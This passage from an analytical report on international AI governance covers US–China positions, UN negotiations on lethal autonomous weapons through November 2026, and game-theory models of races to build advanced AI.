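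The United States evidently cared about the content of an agreement even when nobody could enforce it. Fortune (2019) called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff", but it also noted that the White House had recently declined to support the Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge against online extremism that followed the attack on two mosques in New Zealand.

The form of the commitment probably mattered too. American officials could read every clause of the OECD principles before accepting them, but they could not know what a standing panel would recommend in years of future reports. A report that favoured compulsory testing, for example, would have given European regulators an argument to use against American companies.

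In 2018, when Kratsios was leading American delegations to G7 talks on AI, he ruled out only commitments rooted in fear. He later took a harder line, saying in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), "We totally reject global governance of AI."

### What China's documents asked for

In March 2016 a Google system beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in front of more than 280 million viewers, most of them Chinese. Enthusiasm for AI followed in China, according to Brookings, an American think tank. In July 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan. Its goals were for the country to catch up by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become a global leader by 2030.

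The plan also called for China to have, by 2025, an initial set of laws and ethical norms for AI and the ability to assess and control its safety. The government wanted to take an active part in the global governance of AI and to cooperate with other countries on international rules. It encouraged Chinese companies to help write international technical standards, or lead the work, so that the standards would help them sell their products abroad. China therefore wanted rules partly for commercial reasons, which were also part of why the United States wanted few of them.

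Chinese institutions published two lists of principles in 2019. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released the Beijing AI Principles in May with leading universities and an industry group that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The principles called for international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" and continuing research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence. The researchers who had met at Asilomar shared these worries, but the OECD's text, adopted the same week as the Beijing principles, did not mention them. Participants in Foresight's 2018 meeting had guessed that "safety" might sound in China like an obstacle to efficiency. The Beijing text suggests that they were too pessimistic, at least about what Chinese scientists and companies would put in writing.

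In June an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight national principles for governing AI. The committee said that AI should be safe and controllable, and it too called for research into the risks of more advanced systems. It favoured an international framework with broad support, provided that the framework fully respected each country's own principles and practices. Under that condition, a government could have joined without changing how it used AI on its own citizens. In their draft declaration, France and Canada made nearly the opposite demand, asking participants to accept a common set of political values.

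Neither Chinese list was binding. They are good evidence that concern about an AI race and advanced AI was respectable in China, but not that the government would have accepted limits on a technology in which it intended to lead by 2030. No Chinese official is known to have proposed such limits at the meetings held in these years.

China had also had little chance to shape the texts it was asked to support, because it had no seat in the OECD's expert group. It had more influence in UN bodies such as the ITU, where it is a full member. Kratsios complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape UN standards on facial recognition. He was an opponent, but his claim is consistent with China's 2017 plan. The Chinese government presumably saw this as normal participation in setting international standards. American officials were alarmed because a standard written around Chinese surveillance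 products could help those products spread.

Baidu's membership of the Partnership on AI was the main Chinese link to the voluntary groups that American companies had set up. Baidu joined in October 2018 as the first Chinese member and had left by June 2020, reportedly because of the cost of membership rather than a dispute over ethics. It had revenue of about 15 billion dollars in 2019 and could have afforded to stay, so it cannot have valued its seat very highly. Relations between the two countries may have made the seat less useful, but Baidu's departure alone does not prove this. By the middle of 2020, neither the Partnership on AI, the best-known company group, nor the new intergovernmental partnership had a Chinese member.

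### Face to face in Paris

Officials from both countries argued about these matters directly at a roundtable in Paris on 16 and 17 September 2019. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, held it with the Boao Forum for Asia, a conference organisation based in China, and a French foundation. About 60 people took part. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler wrote in *Tech Cooperation at a Precarious Junction* that American officials opened by ruling out cooperation as long as China remained undemocratic and used AI to extend surveillance. The Chinese delegation objected strongly and pointed to America's own "imperfect record on human rights".

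The Europeans wanted binding rules for everyone, partly to calm fears of falling behind in a race. French participants, many of whom had worked on climate negotiations, again suggested first having experts agree on the harms and benefits of AI. Chinese and especially American officials cared more that neither side's companies should have an unfair advantage, though Chinese officials said Beijing was developing its own regulations.

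Burrows and Mueller-Kaler concluded that the main problem was a lack of political will, especially on the American side. They thought the United States would accept losses of its own so long as China lost more, but this is their interpretation, and they do not report any official saying it. The American condition for talks is clearer evidence of the lack of will, since it required China to change its political system first. The United States had accepted the G20 principles alongside China three months earlier, but it evidently did not regard endorsing the same general text as cooperation.

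### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

A few weeks after the Paris meeting, Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing began unofficial, Track 2 talks on AI and national security, an idea that had taken shape over the previous year or so. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, recalled in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that people in both capitals were talking about an arms race, but the two sides hardly discussed it with each other. He feared that each would misread what the other was building, and that this could lead to a conflict neither wanted.

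Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, traced the Chinese side's involvement to an AI session at a forum in Beijing in July 2019. Afterwards Brookings approached the centre's chair, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, about a dialogue between the two countries. The first round took place that October. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest paid for the talks. The teams met in neutral countries, or online during the pandemic, and had held 11 rounds by January 2025.

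Meserole's reason for starting with two countries was that, in his view, useful norms on nuclear weapons had first emerged between the two superpowers and then spread, and norms on AI might do the same. The OECD and the G20 took the opposite approach, beginning with many countries and very general aims. Two parties can discuss a specific danger in more detail, but other countries may not want to adopt rules they had no part in writing.

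The experts discussed how AI systems identify targets, what data should train them and how they could comply with international law. They soon discovered that they were using the same words in different senses, so they decided to write a glossary. It was published in August 2024, almost five years after the first round. For its first six terms, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", it listed each government's definition separately because they had not agreed on a common one. The work was slow and the result modest, but a rule requiring human control is of little use if the parties disagree about what that means.

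Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists several shared understandings: weapons that use AI should respect the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians; humans should oversee or control such weapons; and only humans should take the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings did not say when the experts reached these positions, and some or all may date from after 2020. No joint text from the dialogue's first year names a duty for either government, so the dialogue belongs on step 1 of the scale of results for this period.

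In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which the participants point to as their greatest success. The talks may have helped, especially on the Chinese side, but the United States had already adopted this policy in 2022. Only Chinese officials could say how much the experts influenced Beijing.

Xiao said at the Brookings event that the dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had limited its progress. R. David Edelman, an American participant, was blunter about the governments, describing the setting in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He thought unofficial talks were useful because experts could explore ideas while governments kept "total deniability".

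### Where the positions met

By mid-2019 both governments had endorsed general principles of safe AI, but neither wanted binding international rules on its civilian AI industry. Each could agree with the aim of a rule that developers should test a system before release, but neither proposed that an international body check whether they had done so.

The United States and China disagreed about who should write the rules and on what basis. American officials preferred groups of democracies, where they could make opposing Chinese surveillance part of the group's purpose. China preferred arrangements that included it and left each country's domestic practices alone. No wording could easily satisfy both, because China could not sign a text that condemned its surveillance.

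The United States and China also differed over advanced AI. Chinese advisory bodies had included its long-term risks in their principles, while the White House's technology adviser had dismissed "imaginary beasts". This was contrary to what many Western observers expected, but it had little practical effect because the Chinese texts did not require any laboratory to slow down.

The two countries had the most in common on preventing military accidents. Both would lose if a faulty program mistook a training exercise for an attack. A rule to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would not have required China to change how it policed its citizens, or the United States to regulate its technology companies.

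## The case for a treaty on one use: autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a treaty to guarantee that people would stay in charge of ordinary weapons as well as nuclear ones. The campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations with Human Rights Watch among its founders, began work in April 2013. Chesterman dates the first efforts at global rules for military AI to about 2009, when the International Committee for Robot Arms Control was formed.

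The campaigners asked governments to ban only one use of AI, so complying would not have required anyone to slow down AGI research or regulate medical software. A ban also promised to be concrete, because a government ought to know whether a human approved an attack, while it can argue for years about whether a program poses an "unreasonable safety risk", in the OECD's phrase.

### The campaigners' argument

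International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The campaigners doubt that a machine can make those judgements. An autonomous weapon attacks based on sensor readings and stored descriptions of targets. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

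Suppose a commander sends out such a weapon to destroy lorries carrying ammunition, and an hour later it finds a similar lorry full of refugees. If it kills them, nobody will have chosen to attack refugees. The commander can blame the software, while the programmer can blame the commander for using the weapon on that road. Campaigners want a person to make the decision to attack, partly so that someone can be held responsible for it.

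Many of them also hold that no machine should decide to kill, however accurate it is, and would object even to a weapon that never hit a civilian. Others worry that the weapons will spread to armed groups. They wanted the ban early, before armies came to rely on the technology, and Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts meets to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva* cites a 1995 ban on blinding lasers as proof that states can act before anyone uses a weapon. (Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation that belongs to the campaign.)

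### The opposing states' argument

The states that opposed a treaty replied that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Russia set out this position at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 and said its view had not changed. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, the Russian delegate saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. He said the weapons had big advantages from the standpoint of humanitarian law, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control.

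Autonomous weapons could be more careful than soldiers in some situations. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at any car that fails to stop, while a machine with good sensors and no need to protect itself could wait. If such weapons turned out to be more careful overall, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. But an army can get much of this benefit while soldiers still decide when to fire. For example, a program can warn the soldier that the car contains children.

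The opponents were also right that no legal vacuum exists. But humanitarian law requires feasible precautions without specifying whether a person must approve each target. One army could conclude that a human has to confirm every strike, and another that testing the software beforehand is enough. At the same September meeting, Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", while Russia was asking for more or less that arrangement.

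In 2018 the opponents added that action was "premature" because states had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was and the most worrying kinds did not yet exist. Campaigners considered this a reason to act quickly.

### How the forum works

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has separate protocols for particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, so a ban on autonomous weapons could have been added as another protocol. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, which first met in November 2017.

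The group can only make recommendations to the parties, who decide what to do at their annual meeting or at a larger review conference about every five years. Both the group and the parties work by consensus rather than by vote, so a single objection blocks a text. A government that dislikes a text can let it through and record its reservations. A proposal to negotiate a treaty therefore has to pass both the group and the parties without any government objecting.

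### The sessions of 2018

The group met in Geneva in April and August 2018 under the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists more than 80 participating states, including the United States, China, Russia and Israel. The campaign, the Red Cross and the Future of Life Institute also took part. Unlike the organisers in Dubai, the UN published a list of participants, so the main military powers' attendance is documented.

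In April, Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti called for a ban for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *UN seeks to retain human control over force*. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiations on new law, according to the same account.

China supported a ban only on the use of fully autonomous weapons, so any country, including China, could have gone on designing, testing and stockpiling them. A rival who knew about China's stockpile would have had to trust China not to use it in a war, and would probably have built one too. China also described the weapons very narrowly. Its position paper that April listed five basic characteristics, one of which was that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, a feature few generals would want.

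In August, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the group start negotiating a binding treaty to guarantee "meaningful human control" over a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. France and Germany suggested a political declaration instead, which would set out principles such as human control without creating legal duties. *New law needed now* (Acheson, 2018) reported during the session that the United States and Russia had said they would reject a mandate to negotiate.

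The talks ended after one in the morning on Saturday 1 September. In *Mind the downward spiral*, Acheson (2018) named Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States as the states that blocked anything beyond another year of discussion. Acheson works for Reaching Critical Will and was not a neutral observer, but the account fits what the American and Russian delegations had announced two days earlier. Regina Surber of the ICT4Peace Foundation was also unimpressed, and called for "dialogue instead of monologues" in the subtitle of her *Summary report on the 2nd Session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018).

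The conclusions of the official report make this disagreement hard to see. Under options, the group recorded that delegations had proposed a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, and further discussion of existing law. It then noted that "a view was also expressed that no further legal measures were needed", without saying which states held that view or how many. The group also wrote that the options were "not necessarily mutually exclusive". This was true in principle but of little use to Austria, because several states were determined to prevent a legally binding instrument.

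### The guiding principles

The same report contains ten "possible guiding principles". Acheson wrote that few delegations seemed to have expected to negotiate them, and that governments began to realise only on the last day that the text they were agreeing to could affect later talks.

The consensus rule worked against opponents of a treaty in this case. They wanted a reference to the benefits of autonomous weapons, but Brazil, Mexico and four other Latin American governments refused to accept it. The group instead agreed on a principle that "consideration should be given" to using the technology to uphold humanitarian law, which expresses roughly the same idea without the word "benefits".

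In 2019 the group added an eleventh principle, on the interaction between people and machines, and the Convention's parties endorsed the full list that November. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies in full to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Under the principles, states should also consider the danger of hacking and of terrorists acquiring the weapons, and policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology.

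The principle on risk is the closest to a safety rule. Under it, states should assess and reduce risks whenever they design, develop, test or deploy a new technology in any weapon. Suppose a state is building a drone to hunt tanks, and its engineers find that the drone mistakes one tractor in ten for a tank. They record this, recommend that operators take care near farms, and classify the document. The state has assessed the risk and taken a measure to reduce it, so it can claim to have followed the principle. It does not have to keep errors below any set rate, show anyone the assessment or hold the drone back. The guiding principles belong on step 2 of the scale, alongside the OECD's.

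### The trouble with definitions

A ban on autonomous weapons needs a definition of them, and a weapon that many navies already own shows why states could not agree on one. Some warships carry a gun for shooting down incoming missiles. A missile skimming the sea may give the crew a minute or less to respond, so in dangerous waters the captain may switch the gun to automatic. Its radar then finds the missiles, its computer chooses the most urgent target, and it fires without anyone approving the shot.

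The gun is an autonomous weapon if the term means one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Acheson reported that most states in 2018 preferred to define autonomous weapons as those that operate without meaningful human control. The gun probably does not meet that definition, because the captain decided where and when to switch it on and what it should shoot at. It certainly does not meet China's definition, because the captain can switch it off.

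The group did not choose between these approaches in 2018. Some delegations considered a working definition essential, while others thought they could make progress without one. The group noted that autonomy is a spectrum and that technical features alone might not be enough for a definition. It also said that a definition should not prejudge policy, but a navy with guns like this one was unlikely to accept a definition that included them if it might lead to a ban.

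In September 2026 the group agreed on wording that avoided the problem. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained the wording on the last day, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. It classifies a system by what it "is capable of". The group had rejected proposals to go by a weapon's purpose or main function, so calling the ship's gun defensive would not exclude it. In den Bosch also distinguished between targets that people have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation, and a class of targets from which the system chooses. "Incoming missiles" is a class, so on his explanation the gun is a lethal autonomous weapon when the captain leaves it on automatic.

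Governments could accept such a broad description because it did not ban anything by itself, and the prohibitions would come separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to limit the others to attacking objects that are military by nature. A missile in flight is plainly military, so the navy could keep its gun that fires at missiles automatically. A gun that fired automatically at small boats would be harder to justify, because some small boats belong to fishermen. Separating the description from the prohibitions seems much better than searching for a perfect definition, but the group took almost nine years to reach the description alone.

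### The pledge of July 2018

Researchers and companies made their own commitments without waiting for diplomats to agree. On 18 July 2018, at a world congress on AI, more than 200 companies and organisations and 2,600 individuals published a pledge, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 6*. They promised not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or support anyone who did. The pledge covered much more than China's ban on use. The signatories also called on governments to agree on strong laws against the weapons.

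The pledge identifies who made the promise and what they will not do, which none of the principles that governments adopted in these years does. But nobody had the job of checking compliance, and the missing definition again leaves room for dispute. A company could sell an army software that picks targets for an officer to approve, and argue that the officer's approval puts the product outside the pledge. Critics would disagree if the officer had five seconds to approve each target, and nobody has the job of settling the dispute. The pledge falls between steps 2 and 3, like OpenAI's promise to help a rival.

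A month earlier, Google's employees had won a more specific commitment. After about 4,000 of them protested against Project Maven, under which Google helped the American defence department to analyse drone footage, the company said it would not renew the contract. When the contract ran out, anyone could check whether Google had kept that promise. Google also published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons. That commitment was voluntary, so Google was free to remove it, and did so in February 2025.

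### From 2019 to the expert group's final text

The Convention's review conference of December 2021 ended without progress towards binding rules. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked progress. In 2023 the parties gave the expert group the more useful task of formulating "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let governments work on the contents of a treaty without committing to one.

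Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 (Russia, Belarus and North Korea), with 15 abstentions. The following year's resolution asked the Convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported a call in the Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument. These votes showed how isolated the opponents were, but the Assembly can't change the Convention or oblige its parties to negotiate.

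The expert group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The text describes the weapons and covers human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility. It requires that people can understand how a weapon will behave and its likely effects. The text is much more substantial than the guiding principles, and some clauses use the word "must".

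Before the adoption, Turkey said that it read the clauses containing "must" as restating obligations that each state already had, without creating new ones. It added that the text did not require constant human control and should not become the basis for a treaty. Austria, by contrast, complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Governments disagreed about what the text committed them to, which is partly why all of them could accept it.

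### The review conference of November 2026

Seven countries, with Brazil and Austria among the leaders, asked the review conference to open negotiations. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Around 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and the conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

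Delegates spent hours on the final night of the talks on a few words. Some governments objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The expert group will also recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding treaty was "still open; it's not closed", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "diplomats are very slow". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

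Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine, although outsiders often cannot establish how much a human was involved in a given strike. A ban that looked easy to check in principle is hard to check in a war, because a drone that chose its own target leaves the same wreckage as one that a pilot guided. Chesterman adds that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of such weapons because they sympathize with its cause. Some who support a ban in principle may find it harder to insist on one when a friendly army is using the weapons to defend itself.

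Focusing on a single subject helped the negotiators. Unlike the Dubai roundtables, the expert group had one topic, delegates who spoke for their governments, and a convention to which they could attach the result, and it eventually produced a detailed text. But a narrow rule also lets each defence ministry work out which weapons it would lose. The United States and Russia could endorse the G20's general principles without giving up anything in particular, while accepting a protocol on autonomous weapons would have meant giving up specific weapons.

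The official forum had a similar drawback, because it included the states whose weapons mattered most but let any one of them block the rest. Some observers and former military officials now want to try a process outside the Convention, an idea Acheson raised in 2018. The hundred or so countries that favour binding rules could then write a treaty without Russian or American consent. It would bind only the states that joined, and they would have to decide whether a ban was still worth having if the leading developers of these weapons had refused it.

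## Whether rivalry prevented agreement

According to the rivalry explanation, the parties of 2015–2020 knew what a useful rule would require, but each expected to gain by staying free of it. The explanation centres on their fear of being bound by rules that their rivals had not accepted. A weapons treaty without Russia or the United States, for example, would limit its members but not their most dangerous potential opponents.

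If nobody knew what rules to write, then ignorance rather than rivalry prevented agreement. On autonomous weapons, the parties knew well enough, since Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed human control over selecting and attacking targets. On AGI, the researchers who wanted a safety standard did not yet have one to propose.

"Expected to gain" also covers two situations. A government may refuse a rule because it doubts that others will keep it, or because it would gain from breaking the rule even if everybody else kept it. Diplomacy can do much more to reduce that doubt than to remove the gain from breaking the rule, as two simple games show.

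### When talking is enough

Suppose two developers each have to decide whether to finish their safety tests before releasing a system. A careful developer finishes them and a hasty one does not. Their situation may be a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. One developer's payoffs might then look like this, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers:

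| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Hasty | 3 | 2 |

If the developer is sure that its rival will be careful, it should be careful too, because care is then worth 4 and haste 3. If it is sure that the rival will be hasty, it should hurry, because haste is then worth 2 and care 0. Usually it will be unsure. If it gives probability *p* to the rival being careful, care is worth 4*p* on average and haste is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Care is the better choice only when *p* is above 2/3.

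A developer will hurry if it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival will be careful, but will finish its tests if it puts the chance at 70 percent. A few good meetings might raise its estimate that much. This would not take a treaty, inspections or fines, because neither developer has any reason to cheat once both are careful.

A meeting can change other conditions for cooperation besides trust. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, analyses the general version of this game. It finds that companies are also more likely to cooperate when they gain more from all being careful, when a careful company loses less if others are not, when a company gains less by cheating, and when they all fear the result of everyone rushing. If the winner of a race has promised to share its profits, so that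 a careful developer left behind gets 1 instead of 0, that developer needs to be only 50 percent confident that its rival will also be careful. This is a good argument for the profit-sharing schemes that safety researchers discussed, and for the Tokyo participants' wish to make it "okay to come second".

### When talking fails

In a prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at the American research organisation RAND devised in 1950, the payoffs are different:

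| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Hasty | 5 | 1 |

Each developer now does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, scoring 5 instead of 3 if the rival is careful and 1 instead of 0 if the rival hurries. Both would still prefer that both were careful (3 each) than that both hurried (1 each), but they can sincerely agree to be careful and then cheat. More trust increases the temptation to cheat, because a developer gains 2 by hurrying when it expects its rival to be careful, and only 1 when it expects its rival to hurry.

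An agreement can still work if the expected penalty for cheating exceeds the gain, which here is 2. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the fine must be above 4, and if they catch one in ten, it must be above 20. A rule that is hard to check therefore needs very heavy punishments, which governments are unlikely to accept or carry out.

Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies do not all skimp on safety, since they, like AI developers, profit from being early. Their most plausible answer was that regulators, courts and customers penalize companies for failures. They also compared two American schemes in which an industry polices itself. The nuclear power industry's scheme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions.

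Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can also punish each other for cheating. Suppose each developer is careful until the other cheats, and hasty from then on. A developer that cheats then gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 every time. With these numbers, being careful is the better choice if each developer thinks another round is more likely than not and would notice the other's cheating. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), points out that this threat is hard to rely on, because AGI might arrive only once and a developer that wins by cheating in the last round cannot be punished in a later one. The threat works better while AGI still seems far away, which is another argument for starting early.

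### The Oxford race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman expressed the fear of racing as a mathematical model. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

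The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster for everybody. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on enmity, which is measured from 0 to 1. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill largely decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

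Surprisingly, more information can increase the risk of disaster. For two fully hostile teams with µ at 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk rises to about 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to about 42 percent if each knows both.

Knowing who is ahead can make a race more dangerous, because a team can react only to a gap it can see. If a team that cannot see the gap cuts its safety level by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point, which does not make up for the extra danger. Suppose instead that everyone knows one team is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level above 0.3, the other team can overtake it by taking even fewer precautions. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. A leader ahead by 1 or more can choose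 total safety, because nobody can catch it.

The risk also depends on how hostile the teams are and how many are competing. If hostility falls by half, the 42 percent risk falls to about 23 percent. With five fully hostile teams instead of two, it rises to about 67 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about rivals' capability can make a race more dangerous. This is a problem for organisers of meetings between rivals, where participants spend much of their time comparing notes. Participants in Foresight's 2018 workshop had the same worry about evenly matched companies. But Armstrong and colleagues added that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They also found that when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team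 to know everything than for each to know only about itself. Information about safety work is also different from information about capability. In a stag hunt, where each side does best by cooperating if the other does too, learning that a rival has finished its safety tests would reassure a careful developer.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the main danger is a long period in which states miscalculate because they don't know how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. She is concerned with war between states, while the Oxford model is about accidents, so openness could make war less likely but accidents more likely.

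In the model, there is no government to punish a careless team, safety always slows a team down, and finishing first is decisive. But Askell and colleagues noted that companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers. The model is a good account of how a race could end in disaster, but it does not show whether the parties of 2018 were in such a race.

### Four games instead of two

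*A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), a prize essay by a student of Allan Dafoe in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, treats the United States and China as two players. It suggests that their choice about cooperating on AI safety could be any of four games: the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or deadlock. In chicken, the worst outcome for each side is that both rush, while in deadlock both sides prefer that outcome to both taking care.

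Which game the two countries are in depends on what each believes about the benefits of AI, its dangers, and how an agreement would divide the gains. In the essay's example of deadlock, each country thinks it has a 70 percent chance of developing beneficial AI alone and a 75 percent chance under an agreement, but the agreement would give it only half of the benefits. Each country's expected payoff is therefore 4.9 if both rush ahead and about 3.1 if they cooperate. Inspections would not help in this case, because neither country wants the agreement.

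The essay is less reliable on the stag hunt. It describes cooperation as the best choice whatever the other side does, but by its own definition, a player whose rival hurries does better to hurry too. Its numerical example has a harm of 17 and a benefit of 7, which makes care the best choice in every case, so it is not a stag hunt. The example does illustrate that countries with enough fear of disaster would not need to trust each other. The essay recommends changing the game by persuading leaders and the public that AI could be catastrophic.

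Later writers have turned this into a more exact test. Abraham and colleagues assume that one of two countries will build AGI, and that haste by either endangers both. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and a careful country has a 25 percent chance of beating a hasty one and a 50 percent chance of beating another careful one. A country that hurries while the other is careful then raises its chance of coming first by 25 percentage points. Since first place is worth 80 more than second, its expected gain is 20. If the expected harm from the danger is below 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 20, both can be careful without either wanting to cheat, as in a stag hunt.

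*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a case in which the rivals are unequal. The leading country fears a catastrophe and pauses, while the country behind sees its only chance to catch up and continues. They argue that a ban could serve both countries' interests if their leaders were afraid enough of losing control of AI, but concede that the prospects for a ban still seem limited. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

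### Which game the parties of 2018 were in

Governments do not publish how they rank possible outcomes, so their stated aims have to serve as evidence. The White House's position in 2018 was closest to deadlock. If Kratsios meant his remark about "imaginary beasts", the White House would have seen a worldwide rule as a loss for the United States even if China had fully complied. In that case, disagreement about the danger did much more than rivalry to prevent an agreement.

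But Kratsios also warned that innovation would "move overseas", which is an argument from rivalry, because businesses can't escape a rule that every country enforces. It isn't clear from his speech whether he objected to any rule at all or mainly to one that his competitors would avoid. A government in a prisoner's dilemma also has a good reason to play down the danger, because this sounds better than admitting that it hopes to benefit from others' caution.

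China's aims are just as hard to classify. Its plan to lead the world in AI gave it a reason to hurry, but its advisory bodies also warned against a race. Its support for a ban on using autonomous weapons, but not on developing them, looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. In Paris in 2019, officials from both countries voiced concern about unfair advantages for companies, which is consistent with either game.

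In September 2017, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, gave the clearest statement of a winner-takes-all view, quoted in the Yale essay: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." For anyone who believes this, only an enormous shared danger could outweigh the value of coming first. But Putin was speaking about a field that China and the United States led, and politicians exaggerate. Russia's later argument that autonomous weapons have humanitarian advantages comes closer to describing a deadlock, since a state that believes it would regard a ban as harmful.

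The leading laboratories described a situation closer to a stag hunt, in which each party does best by cooperating if the others do too. Their researchers had signed the Asilomar principle against cutting corners on safety, and OpenAI's promise to assist a rival makes sense only for a company that does not much mind who wins. But these statements required little of the laboratories at the time, and their investors and customers may have cared a good deal about who won.

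The parties in 2018 therefore probably did not all face the same obstacle to agreement, and they needed different remedies. More meetings might have helped the laboratories, and perhaps the Chinese and American experts who feared misreading each other. For weapons, governments would have needed inspections and penalties. In Washington, somebody would first have had to argue that there was a danger that justified rules, but the safety researchers, who believed this most strongly, mostly met one another.

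### Why rivals signed the G20 principles

The United States, China and Russia all accepted the G20 principles in 2019 despite their rivalry. This is only limited evidence against the rivalry explanation, because a promise that nobody checks or enforces does not change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. A government can sign it and still rush to develop AI. The same is true of the declaration at the British summit of November 2023, in which the United States, China and more than 20 other countries acknowledged the risks of advanced AI (cited in Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

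Yet such texts must place some burden on governments, because the United States bargained over the OECD's wording and at first refused to join the Global Partnership on AI. When it did join, it cited competition with China, so rivalry with one country can encourage agreement among its opponents. Such an agreement is of limited use in restraining a race, because the main competitor is not part of it.

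### What made arms control possible

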